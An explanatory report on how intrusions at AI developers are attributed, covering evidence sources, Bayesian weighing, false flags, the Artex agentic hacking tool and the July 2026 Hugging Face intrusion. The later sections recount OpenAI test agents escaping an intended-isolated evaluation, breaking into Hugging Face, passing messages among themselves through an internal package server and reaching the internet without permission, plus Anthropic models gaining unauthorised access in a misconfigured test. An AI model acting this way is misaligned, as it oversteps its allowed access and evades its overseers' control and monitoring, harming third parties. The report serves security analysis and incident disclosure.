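# Attributing intrusions at AI developers with government intelligence and law enforcement

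## What does attributing an intrusion mean, and why do AI developers need governments for it?

In computer security, attribution is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who carried out an intrusion and on whose behalf. An intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's systems or premises. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, attract intrusions because they hold things that are expensive to make but cheap to copy. After a break-in, most of the traces are on the company's own machines, but governments hold most of the legal powers and secret sources that could link those traces to whoever was responsible.

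*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argued that attribution is a matter of degree rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. How the attacker got in is a narrow question that a forensic team can often answer from the traces left behind. Motive and sponsorship are broader questions, for which investigators have to form and test rival hypotheses. The uncertainty tends to grow as the questions become more political, and more technical detail does not necessarily reduce it.

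### Four questions inside "who did it?"

Attributing an intrusion involves at least four questions: which machine it came from, which person was at the keyboard, which organisation that person worked for, and which state, if any, directed or tolerated the work. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine, the person pressing the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. For AI developers, it is useful to separate the responsible party into organisation and state, because a firm that steals for its own profit calls for quite a different response from one that steals on a ministry's orders.

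Tarn Labs, a fictional AI developer, discovers on a Monday that someone copied a model's weights over the weekend. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. The security team finds that the intruder used an engineer's account and sent the files to a rented server in Rotterdam. The team now knows which machine received the files but almost nothing about who was responsible, since anyone with a payment card, their own or someone else's, can rent a server.

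Dutch police then obtain the hosting company's records, which show that the renter once carelessly logged in from a home connection. Investigators trace it to a programmer in another country. He works for a small security contractor by day and sells stolen data in the evenings, so they can't tell whether he broke in for his employer or for himself. Months later, a former colleague hands over messages in which the contractor's manager assigns him the job, which establishes that the contractor was responsible. But the contractor has two big customers, a private AI company and its own country's intelligence service. Either might have ordered the theft, or the contractor might have stolen the weights in the hope of selling them, while the intelligence service knew and let it happen. Investigators may never find out which.

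States have reason to hand the operational work of an intrusion to non-state hackers, because doing so obscures their own part and makes them harder to hold to account. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, a paper on state-directed intrusions, is about this practice.

Investigators can also learn the answers in the opposite order. Suppose a source in the ministry tells an allied intelligence agency that the ministry has just received Tarn's weights. The agency then knows which state benefited, but not who typed the commands or from where. Rid and Buchanan note that intelligence or the political context may alert people well above the technical level to an incident before any alarm goes off on the network.

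### Who holds which evidence

Tarn has the logs, the disk images (exact copies of a machine's storage) and the staff records of who had access to the weights, who was on holiday that weekend and who resigned in March. Outsiders cannot reconstruct most of this if the company does not keep it.

Cloud providers and security firms know less about any one victim but see many at once. They can notice that the Rotterdam server also appeared in a break-in at a bank. Analysts call a searchable trace like this an indicator of compromise, and call an attacker's habitual tools and methods tradecraft. When several intrusions share enough indicators and tradecraft, analysts group them into an activity cluster and track it under a label, often long before anyone can identify the attacker.

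AI developers have recently begun to hold this kind of evidence themselves. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers suspected state groups, profit-seeking criminals and politically motivated individuals who used Claude models in cyber operations, and Anthropic tracks such actors under its own labels. If an attacker uses one developer's model to break into another developer, the victim's competitor may well hold the best record of the operation.

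Law enforcement can compel a hosting firm, a bank or a phone company to produce records, and can arrest and question people. In the United States the FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, while CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, helps the victim recover. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, may have a source inside the attacker's organisation that nobody else can get. Rid and Buchanan use the intelligence term "aperture" for the range of sources investigators can draw on in a case. A company's aperture is narrow, since it may see its own network very well but nothing of the contractor's office.

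Hiring former intelligence and law enforcement officials only partly helps AI developers attribute intrusions. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years as its head of corporate security in August 2025, and that a former head of the NSA sits on its board. Such people know how a foreign intelligence service works and whom to call, but they cannot subpoena records or intercept communications on a company's behalf.

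Governments have the opposite weakness, because they depend on victims for the traces. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution*, private investigators produce important technical evidence, but they lack the power to enforce consequences and may have no incentive to accuse anyone publicly. States base many of their accusations on intelligence they refuse to share, which leaves outsiders unsure how they reached their conclusions. Tarn, too, could get a name from an official and have no way to check it.

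### What attackers want, and which attackers there are

Model weights top most lists of what intruders might steal from an AI developer. According to RAND (2024), a US research organisation, the weights are the product of all the data, computing power and know-how that went into training, and a thief gets that product without paying for it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the hardware to run them and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report, the main fear is hostile actors running a stolen model without some of its safeguards or any oversight from its developer, more than leaked chats.

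Training methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowledge of them is spread over code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that an outsider can pick up some of it from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A theft like that may leave nothing in any log, so investigators would have to examine people's travel and contacts and conduct interviews.

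Attackers also want credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, to get into a developer's systems and sometimes as the goal itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, the code that lets software call a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip arrived in April 2026. Nobody took weights or reached customer data. Attackers also target user data, because people tell chatbots things that a blackmailer or a foreign intelligence service would like to know.

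Among possible attackers, states get the most attention. The security firm CrowdStrike said in June 2026 that hackers affiliated with China had posed the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Criminals mostly want money. Insiders already have access, and they are hard to categorize because they may be working for somebody else. In its stock-market filing, which Constantin quotes, Anthropic wrote that people seeking jobs under false identities have targeted it and that it expects more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Competitors can also act without breaking in. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused China-based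 AI companies of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Since 2026 investigators have had to consider AI agents that act without orders. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and they reached the internet because a third party had misconfigured the test environment. Investigators also traced that month's intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to OpenAI's models. The four questions fit such cases badly because there is a machine and an organisation that was running the model, but nobody was at the keyboard or gave the order.

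### What "level 3" implies about states

The strength of a developer's defences partly determines how seriously it should take the possibility of a state attacker. RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers a system could withstand.

| Level | Operations that a system at this level should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted attacks |
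| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sit at or just below level 3. It cited two unnamed people, and The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not verify the account. Public evidence for the exact grade is therefore thin, but the general picture has better support. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, saying on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic acknowledged in August that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated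 insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

If that is right, a capable state can probably steal the weights even without one of its rare, top-priority operations. In RAND's scheme, protection against even routine state operations begins at SL4, and RAND estimates that the leading state groups can mount more than a hundred of these a year. In 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach and thought companies would likely need help from the national security community to achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since begun to specify what SL5 would require. The levels are rough, though. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

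The company might also never notice an intrusion. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A developer's first sign of an intrusion could easily be a call from an official. This is the best argument for Rosen's proposal that the government give AI companies classified threat assessments.

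A successful break-in is not always the work of a state. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI with the help of a rival's model. At a company with SL4 defences, a theft of weights would by itself narrow the suspects to a handful of governments, but at a company just below SL3 they would still include criminal gangs and unhappy employees. Weaker security makes an intrusion more likely and also harder to attribute, because more kinds of intruder could have carried it out.

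### Does it matter to the defender who came in?

There is a reasonable case for not trying to identify an intruder. Fixing the flaw costs the same whoever exploited it, and the company cannot arrest anyone. It may never learn who was responsible, or may learn months too late for the answer to help, and the money spent on investigators could have paid for better security. Rid and Buchanan observe that organisations that find no obvious damage often reason this way, improving their defences and skipping the expensive investigation. They accept that this is to some degree unavoidable.

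It is probably the right choice for most intrusions. Lin argues that the kind of attribution worth having depends on what the decision-maker wants to do, and a team that only wants to block a server needs only its address.

The argument is weaker if the attacker may have more than one way in. RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and warns that strong defenses against one category do not make up for gaps in another. If Tarn's intruder was a lone thief who bought an engineer's password, new passwords and a few rebuilt machines may be enough. If he was working for an intelligence service, Tarn should look for a second foothold, perhaps through a supplier or an employee, and try to find out how he got the password. Without some idea of who the attacker is, the security team does not know where to search or when it can reasonably stop.

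Closing the security hole also doesn't bring the weights back. A criminal might sell access to the model or use it for fraud. A rival firm might build it into a product, where somebody could eventually recognise it. A state might secretly use it in hacking operations for years. Tarn would want to warn different people and prepare for different harms in each case.

The remaining options are legal and diplomatic, and each requires identifying something different. The address of a server is enough to ask a hosting company to shut it down, but prosecutors need to identify a person. A lawsuit or a sanction can name the contractor. A diplomatic protest requires identifying the state responsible, and a government has to be willing to make the protest.

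Attribution can help a developer do more than "just fix the hole", but most of its defensive value comes from knowing what kind of attacker it was and how that attacker usually works. Investigators can often learn this from an activity cluster with no name attached. Tarn can finish cleaning its network without learning which customer paid the contractor. The foreign ministry needs to know that to decide whether to protest, and it may want Tarn's logs and staff records long after Tarn has stopped needing the answer.

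## How do investigators get from technical traces to a named attacker?

Tarn's investigators start with addresses, files and login times, none of which identifies the attacker by name. They group these traces, compare the group with what they know about earlier intruders, and test rival explanations against each other. If one explanation fits better than the rest, they look for evidence from outside the network that could confirm or refute it. They rarely follow these steps in strict order, because a new trace can break up a grouping that looked solid a week earlier.

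### Grouping the traces

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) gave analysts a standard way to record what they find. It treats each hostile step as an event with four corners: an adversary, a capability (such as a program or technique), the infrastructure over which the adversary uses it (such as a server or email account), and a victim. Analysts rarely know all four at first, so they use the ones they know to search for the others, a process called pivoting.

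Tarn knows the victim (itself) and one piece of infrastructure, the rented server in Rotterdam that also turned up in the break-in at a bank. The intruder left a small program on the bank's machines, and the program's settings contain the address of another server. Tarn searches its own logs for that address and finds logins nobody had noticed.

An activity thread is the sequence of events at one victim. For example, someone steals a password, logs in, looks for the weights and copies them out. Analysts then compare threads from different victims and put similar ones into an activity group, the paper's term for an activity cluster. The result depends heavily on which features they compare. Grouping by server may combine two gangs that rent from the same provider, and grouping by malware may combine everyone who bought it. This is one reason security firms often track what may be the same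 hackers under different names.

The paper also separates the adversary into an operator, who carries out the intrusion, and a customer, who benefits from it. A cluster mostly describes an operator, such as the programmer in Tarn's case.

### Comparing the group with known attackers

In 2018 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. The guide tells analysts to compare tradecraft, infrastructure, malware and intent, and to add what security firms, journalists and academics have reported. Tradecraft comes first because people find it harder to change their habits than their tools. But once a group's habits are public, others can copy them, which makes them weaker evidence. Analysts judge intent from context, such as who would want Tarn's weights this month and what the intruder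 saw but left alone. According to the guide, nearly all successful attributions have depended on attackers' mistakes in hiding themselves. The Tarn programmer's careless login from home is a typical example.

Rid and Buchanan's Q Model divides attribution into three levels. Investigators ask how the intrusion worked at the tactical level, what kind of operation it was and what kind of attacker could run it at the operational level, and who was responsible and why at the strategic level. Each level needs different people, because a team made up only of engineers will probably answer only the technical questions. These people should also correct one another's conclusions. For example, a forensic team might infer from clumsy malware that the attacker is an amateur, while a specialist on the region might know of an intelligence service that buys cheap tools and throws them away.

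### What would it take to fake each clue?

Attackers know that analysts make these comparisons, so a clue is stronger evidence if it would have been hard to plant. The table lists clues from easiest to hardest to plant, though the order is debatable, especially in the middle.

| Evidence | What an attacker needs in order to fake it |
|---|---|
| Names and text in traffic or files | To type a different word |
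| Source addresses and rented servers | A few dollars, or access to someone else's machine |
| Publicly available tools | To download them |
| Working hours | To keep another country's timetable for weeks |
| Private malware | A stolen copy, or a good imitation |
| Habits across many intrusions | To study another group and copy it without slipping |
| Records at hosting firms, banks and phone companies | A false identity that holds up at several companies |
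| Intercepted conversations, or a source inside the attacker's organisation | To deceive an intelligence service |

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, shows how weak the top rows are. It warns that attackers may alter the user agent, the line of text a program uses to identify itself to a website. Cloud companies also reassign addresses, so an address an attacker used in October may belong to a harmless business by December. The FBI therefore asks companies to corroborate its list of addresses before acting on it.

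A clue can be hard to fake and still not narrow the search much. An intruder's working hours, for example, are hard to fake because few hackers will work nights for a month to mislead an analyst. But those hours only suggest a time zone, which may contain a billion people.

### Weighing rival hypotheses

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book the CIA published, recommends listing all the plausible explanations first and then asking how well each piece of evidence fits every one of them. Evidence that fits them all equally well cannot help anyone choose, however impressive it looks. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, puts this into numbers. In its odds form it is:

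odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

A simplified version of Tarn's case has two suspects, a state group and a criminal group. Based on past break-ins at similar companies, investigators think the criminal group is twice as likely to be responsible, so the odds for the state group start at 1:2. Those odds may be too low, because victims of state intrusions often keep quiet about them or never notice, which leaves many out of the known cases. Investigators then find three clues.

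The intruder worked office hours in the state group's time zone, but many criminals there do too, so the ratio is only 1.2. The intruder also logged in through a server that analysts had seen only in the state group's operations. Investigators guess that the state group would use it in 20% of intrusions like this one and the criminals in 2%, which gives a ratio of 10. The intruder also took the weights but not the customers' card details, which investigators think is twice as likely for the state group.

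| | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the state group | Odds if others could have rented the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any clues | | 0.5:1 | 0.5:1 |
| Office hours | 1.2 | 0.6:1 | 0.6:1 |
| Login server | 10, or 2 if others could have rented it | 6:1 | 1.2:1 |
| Choice of files | 2 | 12:1 | 2.4:1 |

Odds of 12:1 equal a probability of 12/13, or about 92%. Now suppose investigators learn that the server's owner rents it to anyone who pays, so they raise their guess for the criminals from 2% to 10%. The ratio for that clue falls to 2, the final odds to 2.4:1, and the probability to 71%.

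Every ratio behind the 92% is a guess, so the figure isn't a measurement. The calculation is more useful for showing which guess matters most. Tarn's team would learn more from a week finding out who else rented that server than from another month of login times.

### Clues that overlap, and culprits nobody listed

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that under each hypothesis one clue does not make another more likely. Suppose investigators also find a hacking program on the login server that has previously appeared only in the state group's intrusions. On its own, this clue might also have a ratio of 10, and including it would raise the odds to 120:1, or above 99%. But if the program was already on the server when the intruder rented it, anyone with the server had the program too. The extra ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at 12:1. Similarly, if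 three security firms name the same group but all relied on one original report, their findings should count as one clue.

A worse problem is that the rule only compares the hypotheses on the list. If investigators add a rival AI company that hired a freelance hacker, and give it the same starting weight as the state group, then the state, criminals and rival begin at 1:2:1. If all three clues fit the rival exactly as well as they fit the state, the weights become 24:2:24, and the state group's probability drops from 92% to 48%, although no evidence has changed. The state is still 12 times as likely as the criminals, but only as likely as the rival. Investigators into the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which turned out to involve OpenAI's models, would probably have needed a longer list than usual.

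Adding an "other" category helps a bit, though it is hard to estimate how well the clues fit a culprit nobody has thought of. Evidence from outside the network, such as a hosting company's payment record or a message in which a manager assigns the job, helps more. Such evidence would be very surprising if the hypothesis were false, so its likelihood ratio may be in the hundreds. It can also point to a suspect nobody had considered.

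### False flags and borrowed tools

Malware took down the organisers' website and the stadium's Wi-Fi during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Researchers called it Olympic Destroyer, and within days they found that it resembled Russian, Chinese and North Korean malware.

The strongest clue seemed to be a hidden record inside the file. Microsoft's compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into a working program, lists the tools it used there. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, reported in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* (2018) that this record exactly matched one from malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Its researchers then compared the record with the rest of the file and found that the program relied on components newer than the listed tools. Someone had copied the record from a Lazarus program,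 suggesting an attempt to frame North Korea.

Matonis, an analyst at the American security firm FireEye, made more progress by studying how the malware was delivered instead of its code. Greenberg recounts in *Sandworm* (2019) that Matonis traced malicious documents from the same campaign to web domains, and traced those domains to the 2016 intrusions at US state election boards. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this attack and several others. The attackers had disguised the program but had not rebuilt everything they used to deliver it, which would have taken far more effort.

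Turla, a hacking group that researchers widely link to Russia, did something harder to catch by working through another group's tools and servers. *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims*, a joint advisory that the NSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in October 2019, describes how Turla broke into Iranian hackers' systems and took their tools. Turla then searched for the Iranians' existing backdoors in at least 35 countries and tried to use them. It also sent out its own malware through the Iranians' control servers. The agencies thought the Iranians almost certainly did not know about this. In 2017 the NCSC had described two of the tools as ones that Turla used, and only later concluded that they were very likely Iranian in origin.

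A check like Kaspersky's would have found nothing wrong, because the malware and the servers really were Iranian. The agencies could identify a second operator because in some cases an Iranian IP address had installed the malware and Turla's infrastructure had connected to it later. A single victim with a few weeks of logs would reasonably have blamed Iran.

Both deceptions eventually failed, but that says little about how often deception works. Investigators can only write up the false flags they notice.

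### Artex and the breaches at US agencies

Artex is a program for penetration testing, in which security staff look for weaknesses in a system by breaking into it with the owner's permission. A Chinese engineer who publishes as Autumn-27 put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and a team of AI agents scans the target, tries to exploit known weaknesses and builds on whatever works. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an advisory of 13 November, says the fastest intrusions took under three hours from first targeting to privileged access. Artex has no AI model of its own. Users can connect it to Claude or GPT, but the FBI found that attackers mostly choose cheap Chinese models from the DeepSeek family.

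Hackers were using Artex, an AI hacking tool, by August. In October its developer denied any part in the attacks, said the tool was for authorised testing, and withdrew the code, but other people already had copies. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), the security firm ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families, some under new names. One tampered version, which users downloaded about 9,000 times, gave outsiders control of the computer that ran it. Therefore, an investigator who finds the machine behind an attack can't assume its owner was the only person using it.

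Very different groups adopted Artex, and Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six. Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese state groups, and Arghire (2026), in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, links a third, Storm-0940, to China. Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. Storm-3358 is financially motivated, and Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) dates its attacks on financial firms to October. Finding Artex on a network might have shortened the list of suspects a good deal in early August, when few people had the tool, but by November it shortened the list only slightly.

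That month intruders got into several US government systems. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) describes how much each agency has acknowledged. The ODNI confirmed an intrusion into an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse open sources. The Agriculture Department blamed a cyber threat for an outage of the online systems it uses to pay farmers. The FBI has not publicly commented on the National Crime Information Center, its police database, although CNN's sources described an investigation into an apparent breach there. The Jerusalem Post's headline called the CIA and FBI systems classified, but at least the ODNI system that the CIA uses is not.

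The case against China built up over about two weeks. In late November the New York Times reported the breach of the intelligence system and said early signs suggested China. According to Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026), the Times reported on 4 December that officials had become more confident. Inquisitr's summary of the Times report, *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), says officials were "quite confident" about the intelligence system but thought China-linked hackers were probably responsible for the police database breach.

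The officials cited the use of Artex, the choice of targets and other forensic details. The use of Artex is modest evidence, because it makes China a likelier culprit than a country whose hackers have not taken up the tool, but hardly a likelier one than North Korea. An intelligence system and a police database are natural targets for almost any spy service, and farm payments are a less obvious target for espionage. The forensic details may well be the strongest part of the case, but officials have not published them.

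SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, found the most concrete public clue. Activity on a server that the hackers appeared to be renting matched working hours in China. Singapore, Taiwan, the Philippines and Western Australia keep the same time as Beijing, and Cambodia, where YAC News places one of the criminal gangs that use Artex, is one hour behind. The hours make an operator in Europe or the Americas less likely, but they don't show whether a Chinese operator works for a ministry or is a criminal. They are evidence only if the hackers really were using that server.

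Expert opinion mostly helps investigators judge how likely each suspect is before they consider the technical evidence. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told the Times that China's security services keep long target lists and are often among the first to use a new tool. But officials and researchers said that so many successful break-ins at once was unusual for Chinese operators. Officials thought AI had probably made the pace possible, which is plausible, but AI would have helped any other attacker just as much.

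China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation as a smear. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that Beijing routinely denies such allegations. The denial is therefore almost no evidence either way, since the embassy would have issued it whether or not the accusation was true. Better reasons for doubt are that the officials spoke anonymously, no agency has made the attribution publicly, and Reuters could not verify the report. In August the Justice Department also had to correct an announcement about a different Chinese operation, after implying that hackers had breached the Senate and the Federal Reserve when they had only targeted them.

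On the public evidence, a China-linked operator is more likely than any single alternative, but that evidence alone would not justify great confidence. The officials have not said publicly whether the hackers work for the Ministry of State Security, the army or a contractor. In the Diamond Model's terms, they have a rough idea of the operator but have not named a customer.

### Do AI agents erase an attacker's habits?

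Analysts used to learn a lot about intruders from their misspelled commands, favourite tricks and breaks. When Artex runs the intrusion, a model picks the commands, and it may pick much the same ones for a North Korean officer as for a fraudster in Cambodia. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports the company's view that Artex uses only existing techniques and that its most reliable sign is a wide variety of requests in a short time, with variations on whatever failed. This pattern helps a defender recognise Artex but does not identify the person who started it.

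The fingerprints in the FBI's December notice have the same limit. They include the word "artex" in user agents and file names, and accounts that appear within seconds of each other. Artex produces these traces no matter who uses it, so a criminal who wanted to look Chinese could leave them by downloading and running the tool.

Yet AI-run intrusions can leave far more evidence than earlier kinds. The FBI calls Artex's traffic "forensically noisy", and Microsoft's researchers found that the tool does nothing to hide itself by default. More importantly, an operator has to tell the agents what to do, and the tool keeps a record. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) covers its October investigation of a China-linked group that targeted more than 200 organisations. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations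 Worldwide* (2026) reports confirmed activity after the break-in at nine of them. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the server controlling the agents intermittently exposed the group's tools, target files and agent transcripts. CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts. At the time of Bot Mutiny's report, no government or victim had publicly confirmed CrowdStrike's attribution.

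VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a similar lapse, in which a single operator ran 66 operations in 16 days from one exposed server and the whole record leaked onto the internet. Victims of an older intrusion would have had to pool their logs to reconstruct a fraction of such a record.

People still choose the targets in these cases. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes the Vapor Panda operator as mostly steering rather than typing. Analysts who get hold of a controller can look for the operator's habits in the language of the instructions, the order of the targets, the files requested and the hours at which new jobs began. North Korea's use of AI has not stopped Microsoft from attributing attacks. *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports that Microsoft tied more than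 100 bait documents to Onyx Sleet, although the file data showed someone producing dozens at a time within minutes, very probably with AI.

Shared tools and machine speed seem to erase the traces of an operator's keyboard habits, while careless operators now leave much better records elsewhere. The net effect on attribution is hard to judge from the published cases, because analysts mostly learned about these operators through controllers left open to the internet. More careful groups will put their controllers behind a password, and finding them will be slow. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 exposed Artex control panels between June and late November, some of which belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

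The company that runs the AI model may hold another copy of the record, since Artex has to send its work to a model at every step. But the name on the account may belong to another victim. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found China-linked groups paying for their AI use with stolen access keys. Investigators may also be unable to get the copy, or it may not exist. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that attacks through Chinese models are harder to trace because the companies behind them do not report misuse, and an attacker who runs an open model on his own hardware leaves no record with any company. In July 2026, up to eight AI agents spent four days inside Taiwanese government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli firm that investigated, could not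 work out which model had run them.

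## How was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face traced to OpenAI's models?

Unusually, both Hugging Face and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of the July 2026 intrusion. Investigators linked it to OpenAI's models after OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about some credentials and the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same intrusion. In Tarn's case, investigators instead worked from a server to a person.

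### What each company knew, and when

The table draws mainly on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| July 2026 | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | An intruder had got into its production systems | Nothing about the intrusion |
| 16 | An AI agent had run the intrusion, but not which model or whose | What Hugging Face disclosed that day |
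| 17 | OpenAI, a customer, was asking about its data | Its own data might be affected |
| 19 | Nothing more about the source, as far as is public | Its test agents were misusing its internal systems |
| 20 | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | The same |
| 21 | OpenAI was about to go public | Enough to announce that its models had done it |

On 16 July Hugging Face suggested that the unknown model might be a commercial model that someone had jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an open-weight model, which anyone can download, used without restrictions. Both explanations assume an attacker who wanted to break in. OpenAI did not suspect itself either, and when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, it was worried that it might be a victim.

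On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, a program that OpenAI uses to supply software packages to its research systems. The alert did not concern Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI was running the test with some safeguards off, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents in the test had turned back to OpenAI's systems after Hugging Face shut them out. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate.

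OpenAI had already missed earlier chances to act on its agents' misbehavior. In late May an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory to exchange messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity took Artifactory down, and security staff rebuilt it and let testing resume. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI therefore had records of the misbehavior well before Hugging Face's disclosure, but nobody connected the two until four days after it.

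Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) puts it around 20 July, citing Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf among others. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, lists a query that OpenAI made as a customer under 16 July. The technical report's date of 17 July is probably the best. Wolf may not have counted a customer's question as a conversation about the source of the hack.

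### Reconstructing the intruder's actions

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline from 27 July. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, in roughly 6,280 clusters. Investigators recovered these actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved the logs while it was fighting off the intrusion, and investigators then compared them with the company's own.

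Reading that many actions by hand would have taken far too long, so Hugging Face used AI models. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The requests contained real attack commands, which forensic work requires, and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

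Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems. GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the material that the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but it did not argue against safety filters as such. OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work.

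This work established what the intruder had done, but on 16 July Hugging Face still could not say who it was. The only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related test. Spies and criminals have little use for the solutions to a hacking test, but someone testing a model on it might want them badly. In hindsight, this pointed towards an AI developer or a research group. It is unclear whether anyone at Hugging Face drew that inference before 20 July. Other evidence pointed elsewhere, since the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories, which a spy might well want.

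### The three matches

The first match between OpenAI's evidence and Hugging Face's was a set of credentials. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform, and asked Hugging Face to rotate (cancel and replace) them. Hugging Face had already rotated two of them and, according to OpenAI, had detected an attacker taking those two. The detection is stronger evidence than the rotation, because companies often rotate credentials as a precaution after an intrusion.

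Even so, a different intruder could have had the same credentials, because the agents had found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. OpenAI does not specify in its account of the exchange whether the two credentials came from that dataset or from inside Hugging Face's systems. The match would be much stronger if they came from inside. OpenAI concluded only that the overlap made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident.

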